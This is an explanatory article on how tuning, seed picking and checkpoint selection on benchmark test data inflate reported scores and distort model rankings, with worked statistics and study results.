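# Benchmark leakage through hyperparameter tuning and model selection, and how evaluators keep comparisons fair

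## What does it mean to tune a model on a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. Tuning a model on a benchmark means using benchmark scores to choose the model's settings, when to stop training, or which saved copy to report in the paper. This matters even if the model never trains on a test example, because its developers keep the version that scores best and report that same score.

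Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how such tuning affects comparisons between models. Their experiments included the language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa and the task RTE, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. For each model they drew thirty random configurations (learning rate, number of passes through the data, random seed and so on), trained a model with each, and scored all thirty on two separate held-out sets. They repeated this thirty times on fresh splits of the data and averaged the results. When they chose each model's configuration on the first set and reported its accuracy on the second, RoBERTa beat DeBERTa by 73.62% to 73.08%. When they instead reported the best of DeBERTa's thirty scores on the second set, but still chose RoBERTa's configuration on the first, DeBERTa took the lead with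 74.65%, even though its trained models were the same.

### Training, validation and test data

The usual safeguard is to divide the data into three sets. The model learns its weights from the training set. Developers use the validation set, which stays out of training, to tune hyperparameters and choose between candidate models. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate or model size, that developers fix before or around training and that the model does not learn from the training examples. After making all their choices, developers use the test set to estimate final performance.

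*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, although statisticians had advised keeping test sets locked away. Anyone can now score a model on a popular test set as often as they like.

A model is tuned on a benchmark when the rows behind its published score also guided a choice about it. The name of the split often doesn't show whether this happened. The organisers of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and GLUE, a set of language tasks that includes RTE, withheld the official test labels, so researchers report results on the validation split instead. Many also use that split to make choices about their models. Fregonara and colleagues list examples. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a software library, scores the model on the validation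 split after every pass through the training data and keeps the best saved state. On the smaller GLUE tasks, the developers of BERT restarted training several times and kept the run that did best on the development (validation) split. The code for three image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels validation scores "test".

### Choices that scores can guide

Developers can tune more than hyperparameters on a benchmark. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, uses the term selection leakage for all cases in which evaluation data influence a method through choices that someone made based on its scores. Besides trying several configurations and keeping the best, a developer can run identical code with ten random seeds, which alter only the chance elements of training, and publish the best result. Or the developer can compare several algorithms on the test rows and present the winner as if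 it had been chosen in advance. Early stopping means ending training when the score on some held-out data stops improving, and if that data is the test set, the developer has fitted the length of training to it. In checkpoint selection, the developer lets training run and then picks the saved state with the best test score. Roth found that seed picking, configuration picking, early stopping and algorithm screening all raise the reported score, by amounts that differ several-fold.

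With large language models, the list extends to things outside the model. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that a score depends on the test harness, meaning the software that poses the questions and marks the answers, and on the elicitation budget, meaning how much effort the evaluators put into getting good answers. A team that tries twenty prompts on the test questions and reports the best result has selected on the test set, just as it would have by trying twenty learning rates. In the paper's audit, only 13% of documents reported an elicitation budget, so readers can rarely check for this.

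### Why ordinary tuning is legitimate

Tuning is fair as long as the search uses different rows from those used to compute the reported score. Some methods need their learning rate tuned for each table, and comparing methods at poor settings would also be unfair.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, built this condition into a benchmark of 51 datasets for prediction on tables, the kind of data found in spreadsheets. The procedure relies on cross-validation, which divides the rows into several parts and holds out each part in turn:

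1. An outer three-fold cross-validation sets aside a third of the rows as test data and leaves the rest for training. The benchmark repeats this ten times on datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times on larger ones.
2. Within the training rows alone, an inner eight-fold cross-validation scores one default configuration and 200 random ones.
3. The configuration with the best inner score wins, and the benchmark records how it does on the outer test rows.

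The winner's inner score is too high because it is the best of 201 tries, but nobody reports that score. The reported score comes from the outer test rows, which had no part in the choice, so it fairly estimates what a user would get by following the same procedure on a new table of the same kind. Tunable methods also all get the same number of tries.

The same principle applies when an AI agent does the searching. In *TabFM-Auto* (2026), an agent rewrites the data preparation around a fixed tabular model and keeps an edit only if it improves a validation score. According to the paper, the agent can access only the training rows of the first outer fold during its search, so it can't see that fold's test rows. But in a three-fold scheme, the test rows of the second and third folds are among the first fold's training rows, so a score averaged over all folds would include rows that the search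 had used.

### Rows and whole datasets

In the leaks described so far, test rows of one dataset guide the choice of a model for that dataset. Benchmarks like TabArena, which rank methods over dozens of datasets, allow a second kind of leak, in which whole datasets guide the design of a model that is later evaluated on them.

Developers of tabular foundation models, for example, pretrain a model once on many tables, often synthetic. It then predicts on a new table without retraining, by reading the labelled rows as context. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, pretrained their model entirely on synthetic tables, so no benchmark table entered training. They still had to choose an architecture, an optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and much else. To measure each component's contribution, they pretrained variants that differed in one component and scored them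 on 60 real datasets that had been used to develop an earlier model, TabPFNv2.

Suppose a developer does this with a dataset called X. Each trial can be free of row-level leakage, because the model is given X's labelled training rows and predicts X's test rows without ever receiving their labels. But the developer then keeps whichever variant did better, so X's test rows have influenced the model and X has become a development dataset. If a benchmark later includes X, even the most careful inner cross-validation cannot undo that influence, because the developer made the choice before the evaluation began. In effect, the 60 datasets are a validation set made up of tables instead of rows.

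As with rows, there is nothing wrong with having such a set. Qu and colleagues excluded their development datasets when they ranked TabICLv2 on TALENT, a collection of 300 tables. They also designed their generator of synthetic tables mostly without looking at scores, partly because fine-grained experiments would have overfitted the validation datasets. In an older example from image recognition, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, model builders often searched for architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and then scaled the promising ones up to ImageNet. CIFAR-10 was legitimate validation data for a ranking on ImageNet, but the same search is selection leakage in a ranking on CIFAR-10 itself. A dataset can thus be a fair test of one model and an unfair test of another, and with pretrained models there are many borderline cases.

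Selection leakage is different from training overlap, in which the training data contains evaluation examples or near copies of them. Training overlap can leave traces in the model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the language model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, after answering one question from the programming benchmark HumanEval, wrote out later test problems with their reference solutions; 96% of the problems leaked this way. A model with only selection leakage cannot reproduce test examples from memory because it was never trained on them. Searching the training data for copies will therefore not detect selection leakage, and deleting copies will not fix it.

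### From scores to rankings

A benchmark with many datasets has to combine its scores into one ranking of methods. Averaging the raw scores would make little sense when the units differ between datasets. TabArena, for instance, measures error in one unit for binary classification, another for multiclass classification and a third for regression. Three summaries are common, illustrated here with an invented example in which methods A, B and C each have an error rate on three datasets (lower is better).

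| Method | Error, dataset 1 | Error, dataset 2 | Error, dataset 3 | Average rank | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 27% | 20% | 1.33 | 1199 | 16.7% |
| B | 10% | 36% | 10% | 2.00 | 1000 | 11.7% |
| C | 12% | 30% | 25% | 2.67 | 801 | 31.7% |

Average rank is a method's place on each dataset, averaged over the datasets. A comes first, first and second, which gives 4/3, or 1.33.

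Elo, a rating system best known from chess, uses only wins and losses between pairs of methods. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, the expected probability that A beats B on a dataset is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A 100-point gap means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 400-point gap means 91%. The benchmark fits the ratings so that these expected rates match the observed wins and losses as closely as possible. Only differences between ratings matter, so one model's rating has to be fixed. Erickson and colleagues set a random forest with default settings to 1000, and the table above sets B to 1000. A beat B on two of three datasets and C on all three, and the best fit places A about 200 points above B and 400 above C.

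Improvability measures how far a method lags behind the best method on each dataset, relative to its own error:

$$\text{Improvability} = \frac{\text{error} - \text{best error}}{\text{error}} \times 100\%$$

The benchmark averages this measure over the datasets, and zero is ideal. On dataset 3, A's error is 20% and the best is 10%, so half of A's error is avoidable. A scores zero on the other two datasets, so its average is 16.7%. B is never that far behind the best, so it wins on this measure, although A leads on the other two measures.

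Disagreements like this turn up in real results. Qu and colleagues found that on TabArena their model, TabICLv2, had a worse average rank (4.82) than AutoGluon 1.5 (3.88), a system that combines many models, yet beat it on 57% of datasets. They suggest that TabICLv2 does badly on a few tables, where it drops several places at once. How many places a method can drop depends on which other methods are compared. If a mediocre fourth method lands between B and A on dataset 3, A's average rank worsens although neither A nor B has changed. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems warns that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top models.

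### Why comparisons suffer more than single scores

Now suppose B's developers pick their configuration for dataset 1 by its test score, and this lowers B's reported error there from 10% to 8.8%, a smaller gain than DeBERTa's in the RTE comparison. B moves ahead of A on dataset 1, which ties the two on average rank, at 1.67, and on Elo. B's improvability falls to 8.3%. A and C have not changed, but their improvability worsens, from 16.7% to 17.4% for A and from 31.7% to 32.2% for C, because the best error on dataset 1 is now lower.

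The reason is easiest to see by splitting each score into two parts, as Fregonara and colleagues do. One part is the accuracy a configuration would have on unlimited data of the same kind, and the other is the luck of the particular rows in the test set. The reported gap between two methods is then

$$\text{gap} = (\text{skill}_A - \text{skill}_B) + (\text{luck}_A - \text{luck}_B)$$

When both developers choose on validation rows, luck on the test rows favours neither method on average. A developer who keeps the best of thirty test scores tends to keep a lucky one, so if only B's developer does this, the second bracket is biased towards B. If both do it with similar numbers of tries, much of the luck cancels. In the RTE experiment, when both models were judged by the best of their thirty test scores, RoBERTa was ahead again, with 74.88% to DeBERTa's 74.65%.

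An extra point and a half from tuning on the benchmark does little harm to someone who only wants to know whether DeBERTa gets about three-quarters of the RTE questions right, but few people consult a benchmark for that. Accuracies tend not to carry over even between similar datasets, while the order of the models often does, which is why the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. Rankings become less reliable when only some developers have tuned on the benchmark. The same problem arises when a developer uses whole benchmark datasets to choose an architecture. If the developer chose it by its scores on ten of TabArena's 51 datasets, it has an advantage on those ten in every pairwise comparison with models whose developers used other tables. The inner cross-validation that TabArena applies to every model does not remove that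 advantage.

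## Why does choosing the best score make it too high, and by how much?

A model's score depends partly on which examples happen to be in the test set. A model that would get 80% of all possible examples right may score 79% on one test set and 81.5% on another. A single score is about as likely to be too high as too low, but when a developer scores many candidates and keeps the best, that best score is usually too high.

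### The error in one score

Write the test score of candidate $k$ as

$$s_k = \mu_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $\mu_k$ is the candidate's skill, or true performance, and $\varepsilon_k$ is its luck, which averages zero over all possible test sets. For accuracy on $n$ independent examples, the typical size of this luck (the standard error) is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}}$$

If a model's true accuracy is 80% and the test set has 1,000 examples, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000} = 0.0126$, or 1.26 percentage points. About two-thirds of such test sets would give a score between 78.7% and 81.3%.

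### The best of K scores

Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates that are all exactly 80% accurate, and suppose for now that the errors in their measured scores are independent. The best score is then 80% plus the largest of the 20 errors. It is below 80% only if all 20 errors are negative, which has about a one-in-a-million chance.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of $K$ errors is on average $\sigma\kappa_K$, where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 candidates $\kappa_K$ is 1.87, so the best score is on average $1.87 \times 1.26 = 2.4$ points too high. The developer would report about 82.4% for a model that is no better than the other nineteen.

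Since $\kappa_K$ has no simple formula, researchers often use an upper bound instead. For any positive number $t$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max \varepsilon_k]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{t \max \varepsilon_k}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{t\varepsilon_k}\right] \;=\; K e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because the exponential of the largest error is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

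$$\mathbb{E}[\max \varepsilon_k] \le \frac{\ln K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln K}$. For the 20 candidates, this is 3.1 points. The table shows how both numbers grow with the number of candidates when each has a true accuracy of 80% and is tested on 1,000 examples. The last column is for candidates with correlated errors.

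| Candidates tried | Expected excess, independent errors (points) | Bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$ (points) | Expected excess, errors correlated at 0.9 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.00 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 10 to 100 adds only 1.3 points. The size of the test set matters more. With 100 test examples instead of 1,000, the standard error is 4 points and the best of 20 candidates scores 7.5 points too high. With 10,000 examples, it scores 0.75 points too high.

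*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared two systems with identical true performance. System A had between 3 and 50 candidates, while system B always had three, and each system reported its best candidate's score on the same data used to select it. System A's score was 1.5 points too high with three candidates and 4.0 points too high with fifty, somewhat less than the bound predicts. System B's score must also have been about 1.5 points too high, so with fifty candidates A would lead by about 2.5 points only because it had searched more.

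The normal distribution is a good approximation for the error in accuracy on 1,000 examples, but it can fit the errors in other kinds of score less well. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves limits that hold for errors of any shape. If all $K$ candidates have the same standard error $\sigma$, the excess cannot be more than $\sigma\sqrt{(K-1)/2}$ when the errors are independent, or $\sigma(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$ when no two are negatively correlated. For 20 candidates and a standard error of 1.26 points, the limits are 3.9 and 5.4 points.

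### Candidates that share a test set

Developers normally score all their candidates on the same rows, which makes the errors correlated. If the test set happens to contain many easy examples, every candidate scores too high. That shared luck can't help one candidate beat another, so picking the winner doesn't favour it. To see how much this reduces the excess, split each error into a shared part $c$ and a part $e_k$ that belongs to one candidate:

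$$\varepsilon_k = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_k\right)$$

Here $c$ and all the $e_k$ are independent normal draws with standard deviation 1, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two candidates. The shared part averages zero and is the same for everyone, so only the $e_k$ affect the choice:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max \varepsilon_k] = \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\sigma\kappa_K$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is $\sqrt{0.1} = 0.32$, which reduces the excess for 20 candidates from 2.4 points to 0.75. The bound can therefore greatly overestimate the excess in practice. In an automated search over tabular models, Zhang and Zhao (*Winning by Peeking*, 2026) measured an excess of only 0.27 points, about a fifth of the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln K}$.

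Viakhirev and colleagues compared shared and separate test questions. They ran one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in eight set-ups that varied the randomness of its answers, whether the prompt contained worked examples and whether the model reasoned step by step. Using its answers to several question sets, they simulated 20,000 selections with a budget of 64 questions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the best score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best set-up when all eight answered the same 64 questions, and 18.9 points above it when each answered its own eight questions.

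Using eight questions instead of 64 raises each score's standard error by a factor of 2.8, but the excess grew sixfold. Part of the remaining difference arises because shared luck cancels only when the questions are the same. Across all the question sets, classifiers and budgets in the study, the excess was a median of 4.9 times smaller with shared questions than with separate ones.

### Three ways to measure the gain

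Papers report the effect of choosing on the test set in three ways, which differ in what they subtract from the best test score:

- Optimism subtracts the chosen candidate's true performance. It measures how far the reported number would mislead someone who wanted to use the model.
- The test-tuning gain subtracts the test score of the candidate that did best on validation data. It measures the advantage over an otherwise identical developer who followed the rules.
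- The gain over a random configuration subtracts the test score of a candidate drawn at random. It includes any real improvement that came from choosing.

When all candidates are equally good, as in the example so far, the winner's whole lead over the average candidate is luck. Real candidates differ, so part of the lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a rule for this case, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. If a share $h^2$ of the variance between measured scores comes from real differences, on average the same share of the winner's lead is real, and the rest is luck.

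Suppose the 20 candidates have true accuracies spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.26 points, the same as the standard error of a score on 1,000 test examples. If the errors are independent, half of the variance in measured scores comes from real differences between candidates. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 1.79 points, and the best of 20 leads the average by $1.87 \times 1.79 = 3.34$ points on average. Half of that lead reflects higher true accuracy, and the rest is measurement error.

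| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best test score among the 20 candidates | 83.34% |
| True accuracy of the candidate with that score | 81.67% |
| Test score of the candidate chosen on 1,000 validation examples | 81.67% |
| Test score of the candidate chosen on 250 validation examples | 81.06% |
| Test score of a random candidate | 80.00% |

Optimism is 1.67 points, half the 3.34-point gain over a random configuration. The test-tuning gain depends on the size of the validation set. If the validation set is as large as the test set, the two are equally good for choosing the best candidate, and the test-tuning gain equals optimism on average. If the validation set has only 250 examples, a developer who follows the rules picks a worse model, and the test-tuning gain rises to 2.28 points. Part of that gain is real, because the developer who tuned on the test set had more data to choose with.

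Papers also differ in how they define optimism. Viakhirev and colleagues subtract the true accuracy of the best candidate from the highest score, but the best candidate isn't always the one with that score. In the MMLU-Pro experiment with shared questions, the winner's true accuracy was on average 0.44 points lower than the best candidate's, so its score was about 3.5 points above its own true accuracy.

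Even with a single candidate, the measured improvement can be too high on average if the developer adopts the candidate only when it scores higher than the current model. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives an example in which a change makes a model worse by exactly as much as the measurement error. If both are one point, the change looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured effect is on average 1.53 points too high, so a loss of one point looks like a gain of about half a point.

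### How large the test-tuning gain is in practice

Fregonara and colleagues measured the test-tuning gain on five benchmarks, using the design described earlier, with thirty configurations per run and thirty runs per model. Three of the benchmarks are the GLUE language tasks RTE, MRPC (recognising paraphrases) and CoLA (judging grammar). The other two are CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a set of one-dimensional signals derived from handwritten digits. The table shows the gain on each benchmark, averaged over the eight models.

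| Benchmark | Examples available for all splits | Average gain (points) | Smallest and largest gain among models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,767 | 1.8 | 1.26 to 2.81 |
| MNIST-1D | 4,000 | 1.1 | 0.72 to 1.56 |
| MRPC | 4,076 | 1.3 | 0.99 to 1.58 |
| CoLA | 9,594 | 0.6 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

The gain is largest on the smallest dataset and smallest on the largest, as the standard error formula would suggest. The high accuracies on CIFAR-10 (92% to 95%) also help keep the gain small there, because scores near 100% vary less.

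Fregonara and colleagues also checked whether the test-tuned CIFAR-10 models were really better by scoring them on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images that other researchers had collected in the same way. The test-tuned and validation-tuned configurations did equally well there, within the noise, so the gain on the original images was luck. When the team tuned directly on CIFAR-10.1 instead, the score rose by about 0.4 points, several times the gain on the larger test sets they drew from CIFAR-10.

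On 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain from tuning on the test set was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which makes it easy to overlook in a single experiment. Unlike the variation between runs, this gain doesn't average out over many experiments, because the best test score in a pool can never be lower than the test score of the candidate with the best validation score in the same pool.

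### Measurements on 2,047 tables

The largest study of these effects is Roth's, on 2,047 public tabular datasets. All the tasks are binary, such as predicting whether a customer will leave. The datasets have between 100 and 946,799 rows, with a median of about 1,900. For each kind of leakage, Roth ran a clean and a leaky version of the same procedure on the same data, with the same five-fold cross-validation, and took the difference in AUC.

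AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a model ranks examples. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A gain of 0.04 means the model appears to order four more of every hundred such pairs correctly.

| What the developer does with the test data | Average change in AUC |
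|---|---|
| Report the best of 10 random seeds | +0.045 |
| Report the best of 10 configurations | +0.040 |
| Report the best of several algorithms | +0.013 |
| Stop training when the test score stops improving | +0.008 |
| Fit the scaling of the input columns on all rows, test rows included | 0.000 |

Picking a seed or a configuration raised the score on 92% of datasets, and early stopping raised it on 76%. Roth had assigned half of the datasets to a confirmation group beforehand, and the effects in that group were almost the same.

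The result for scaling may surprise readers of textbooks, which warn prominently against scaling on all rows. Scaling a column means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If a program computes these from all rows, the test rows influence the model slightly, but their labels don't, and nobody chooses anything by its score. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026), a smaller study with eight datasets, likewise found that scaling on all data changed AUC by about −0.0001, while choosing input columns with the help of the test labels raised it by 0.019. Unlike scaling, choosing columns this way favors those that match the test labels, so it can pick up chance patterns in them.

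#### What the configuration experiment compares

Roth's pool of 19 configurations contained nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five decision trees. The leaky procedure reported the best test score from a random sample of them. The clean procedure picked one configuration at random, so the +0.040 is a gain over a random configuration, not optimism. A random pick is sometimes a model that suits the dataset badly, which a developer who tries ten configurations will usually avoid. Choosing on validation data would also give most of that improvement, without leakage.

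The next table shows how the gain grew with the number of tries. The seeds column comes from a separate experiment with random forests on 1,965 of the datasets.

| Number tried | Best of K configurations | Best of K seeds (random forest) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | |
| 2 | −0.002 | |
| 5 | +0.022 | +0.012 |
| 10 | +0.040 | +0.016 |
| 15 | +0.043 | |
| 19 | +0.044 | |
| 25 | | +0.021 |
| 50 | | +0.024 |
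| 100 | | +0.026 |

The difference in the first row should be zero, because with one configuration there is nothing to choose and both procedures amount to a random pick. Roth attributes the −0.021 to noise in a single test score, but noise should average out over 2,047 datasets. It seems more likely that the procedures differ in some other way that lowers the leaky score. If the same difference applies to the other rows, the gain from ten configurations over a properly matched random choice would be closer to 0.06 than 0.04. The experiment on choosing between algorithms has a similar problem, because Roth found the same +0.013 with one, five or eleven algorithms in the pool.

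The results for seeds also disagree. Ten seeds gave +0.045 in the first experiment but only +0.016 in the one on random forests, and logistic regression gained nothing because its training has no random element. Roth found that a random forest's AUC has a median standard deviation of 0.0027 between seeds. By the formula for the best of K scores, ten seeds should then gain about $1.54 \times 0.0027 = 0.004$ on a typical dataset. Averages over many datasets can be well above this, since scores vary much more on small datasets, but +0.045 still looks high for seeds alone.

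#### How the gain changes with dataset size

Luck affects scores less as datasets grow, while real differences between configurations remain. To separate the two, Roth repeated both experiments on subsamples of different sizes. The ten models in the seed experiment were all trained with the same settings, so Roth treated the gain from seeds as pure luck and used it to estimate how much of the gain from configurations was also luck.

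| Rows | Best of 10 configurations | Best of 10 seeds | Estimated share of the configuration gain due to luck | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.126 | +0.152 | 95% | 232 |
| 200 | +0.074 | +0.094 | 100% | 239 |
| 1,000 | +0.050 | +0.059 | 94% | 239 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 | 88% | 239 |
| 5,000 | +0.036 | +0.007 | 16% | 151 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 | 10% | 152 |
| 50,000 | +0.037 | +0.004 | 9% | 94 |
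| 100,000 | +0.035 | +0.003 | 8% | 94 |

At 100,000 rows, choosing the best of ten seeds gained almost nothing, but choosing the best of ten configurations still gained 0.035. Roth concludes that this remaining gain is real, because some algorithms suit a dataset better than others and more data doesn't change that. Here too, its size depends on the baseline, because the leaky procedure could choose between several algorithms and the clean one used only one.

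The broad pattern matches the theory, but the estimate that about 90% of the gain at 2,000 rows is luck is less secure. If the gain from seeds were pure luck, it should fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rows. Going from 2,000 rows to 5,000 should then lower it from 0.059 to about 0.037, but it fell to 0.007. Roth also switched from 239 datasets to 151 larger ones at that point, which may explain part of the drop. In the main experiment, the gain from configurations was almost unrelated to the number of rows (a correlation of −0.04 with its logarithm), which would be strange if nearly all of that gain were luck on datasets of ordinary size. The safest reading is that luck and real improvement both matter at a few thousand rows, and that luck becomes negligible at tens of thousands.

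### When tuning overfits the validation set

Tuning on validation rows keeps the test score unbiased, but validation scores also depend partly on luck. After a long search, the developer may therefore choose a candidate that was lucky on the validation rows over a better one they had already tried.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this on an artificial problem for which they could compute the true error. They drew 1,000 training sets of 64 points each. On each set, they trained a kernel classifier, which labels a new point by its similarity to the training points, and adjusted its hyperparameters step by step to lower the cross-validation error. Averaged over all the sets, the cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell for only 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

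Tuning more hyperparameters gives the search more chances to find settings that score well by luck. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of a classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version had one setting that controlled similarity across all input columns, and the flexible version had a separate setting for each column. With all its settings equal, the flexible version is identical to the simple one, so it could never do worse if tuning were perfect. After tuning, the flexible version had the lower cross-validation error on 11 of the 13 datasets, but a significantly lower test error on only one. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training rows, the flexible version's test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

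#### Tuning once on all the data

In the same paper, Cawley and Talbot measured what happens when researchers tune once on the whole dataset and then run cross-validation with the chosen settings, which every test fold has already influenced. They compared this shortcut with nested cross-validation, which tunes afresh inside each training fold. The shortcut gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, although the classifier had only two hyperparameters. The largest difference was on a breast-cancer dataset, where the shortcut gave 26.3% and nested cross-validation gave 27.5%. Three different classifiers tuned with nested cross-validation were within a quarter of a point of each other on that dataset, so the shortcut had a much larger effect than the choice of classifier.

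Another shortcut was common in published work on the same 13 datasets, each of which came with up to 100 ready-made splits. Researchers tuned on the first five splits and used the median of the five resulting settings for all the splits. For one classifier, this lowered the measured error on the heart-disease dataset by a full point. It also made that classifier look significantly better than two others that Cawley and Talbot had tuned properly, although the three were about equal when all were tuned properly.

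Reusing test rows caused only some of this bias. Cawley and Talbot repeated the comparison on artificial data, with no test rows used in tuning, and the median still gave a lower error. The median of five tuned settings is less affected by luck than any one of them, so the procedure hid the overfitting that a user with a single training set would get.

#### How often tuning makes a model worse

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave the problem a name and measured how common it is. During a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Each time a new configuration beats it on the validation data, the incumbent changes. Overtuning is the true error of the final incumbent minus the lowest true error of any incumbent along the way:

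$$\text{overtuning} = \text{test}(\lambda^*_T) - \min_{t \le T} \text{test}(\lambda^*_t)$$

Here $\lambda^*_t$ is the incumbent after $t$ configurations, $T$ is the length of the search and "test" stands for the true error. Schneider and colleagues distinguish overtuning from meta-overfitting, which is only a gap between validation and test error. Suppose one configuration has a validation error of 30% and a test error of 40%, and the next has 20% and 35%. Both validation errors are well below the test errors, but there is no overtuning because the search still picked the better configuration.

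Overtuning can be compared across searches by dividing it by the largest improvement each search achieved over its first configuration. Suppose the first configuration has a true error of 30%, a later incumbent reaches 20% and the search ends at 22%. Overtuning is then two points, and dividing it by the ten-point improvement gives 0.2. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first configuration, so the developer would have done better not to tune.

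Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning in searches from seven published collections of tuning results, which recorded both validation and test scores for every configuration. About 60% of the searches had no overtuning, and about 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible improvement. In about 10%, the result was worse than the starting point. Overtuning was rare in FCNet, a collection of neural-network results, but in two other collections it affected more than half of the searches and wiped out the whole improvement in over 15%.

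These shares leave out the 38.5% of searches in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), because the ratio becomes unstable when the possible improvement is close to zero. For the same reason, a value above 1 doesn't always mean a large loss. If tuning could have raised the score by 0.002 but lowered it by 0.003, the ratio would be 2.5, but few users would notice the difference. Overtuning also doesn't measure whether one way of tuning beats another. A search that ends at an error of 22% after passing through 20% has overtuned, but still does far better than an untuned model at 35%.

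To find out what makes overtuning more likely, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 searches of 500 random configurations each, on ten binary classification problems:

- With 5,000 rows instead of 500, the odds of any overtuning fell by about half.
- Scoring configurations by five repeats of five-fold cross-validation, instead of on a single held-out fifth of the data, cut the odds by almost 40%.
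- The odds for CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, were five times those for a regularised linear model.
- Longer searches raised the odds at first, but the effect levelled off well before the 500th configuration.

So tuning without the test rows lowers the scores of flexible models on small tables the most. If a developer tunes such a model on the test rows instead, the published score doesn't show this loss, because the developer never reports the configuration that got lucky on the validation rows.

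## Does tuning on the test set change which method wins?

Tuning on the test set raises a method's score, but the ranking changes only if the score rises by more than the lead it has to close. Suppose method A beats method B by a margin $m$ when both developers tune on validation data. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the test-tuning gains, the points each method would add if its developer tuned on the test set instead. If only B's developer does that, B overtakes A when

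$$g_B > m$$

If both developers do it, B overtakes A only when

$$g_B - g_A > m$$

On the paraphrase benchmark MRPC, Fregonara and colleagues found RoBERTa 0.27 points behind DeBERTa when they tuned both on validation data. Tuning on the test set instead raised RoBERTa's score by 1.18 points and DeBERTa's by 0.99. If only RoBERTa's developer tunes on the test set, RoBERTa wins by 0.9 points. If both developers do, DeBERTa stays ahead by less than a tenth of a point.

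### When every developer tunes on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues designed their study mainly for this case. In every run, they applied both rules, "best on validation" and "best on test", to the same thirty trained models, so any difference in the result comes only from the selection rule. For each run, they drew a training set by sampling with replacement from all the available examples. This leaves out about 37% of them, which they split equally into validation and test sets.

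The study required 36,000 trained models, with thirty runs for each of eight models on five benchmarks. The eight models were small fully connected networks on MNIST-1D, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and pretrained language models on RTE, MRPC and CoLA. On each benchmark, all eight had the same hyperparameters to tune, the same ranges and the same number of tries.

As the previous section showed, the average gain ranged from 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 to 1.8 on RTE. The table shows what happened to the best model's lead over the runner-up. A negative number means the runner-up took first place.

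| Benchmark | Best model and runner-up | Lead, both tuned on validation data (points) | Lead, both tuned on the test set | Lead, only the runner-up tuned on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | MLP-Giant, MLP-Huge | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake, ResNet-9 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| RTE | RoBERTa, DeBERTa | 0.54 | 0.23 | −1.03 |
| MRPC | DeBERTa, RoBERTa | 0.27 | 0.09 | −0.90 |
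| CoLA | DeBERTa, RoBERTa | 1.25 | 1.24 | 0.68 |

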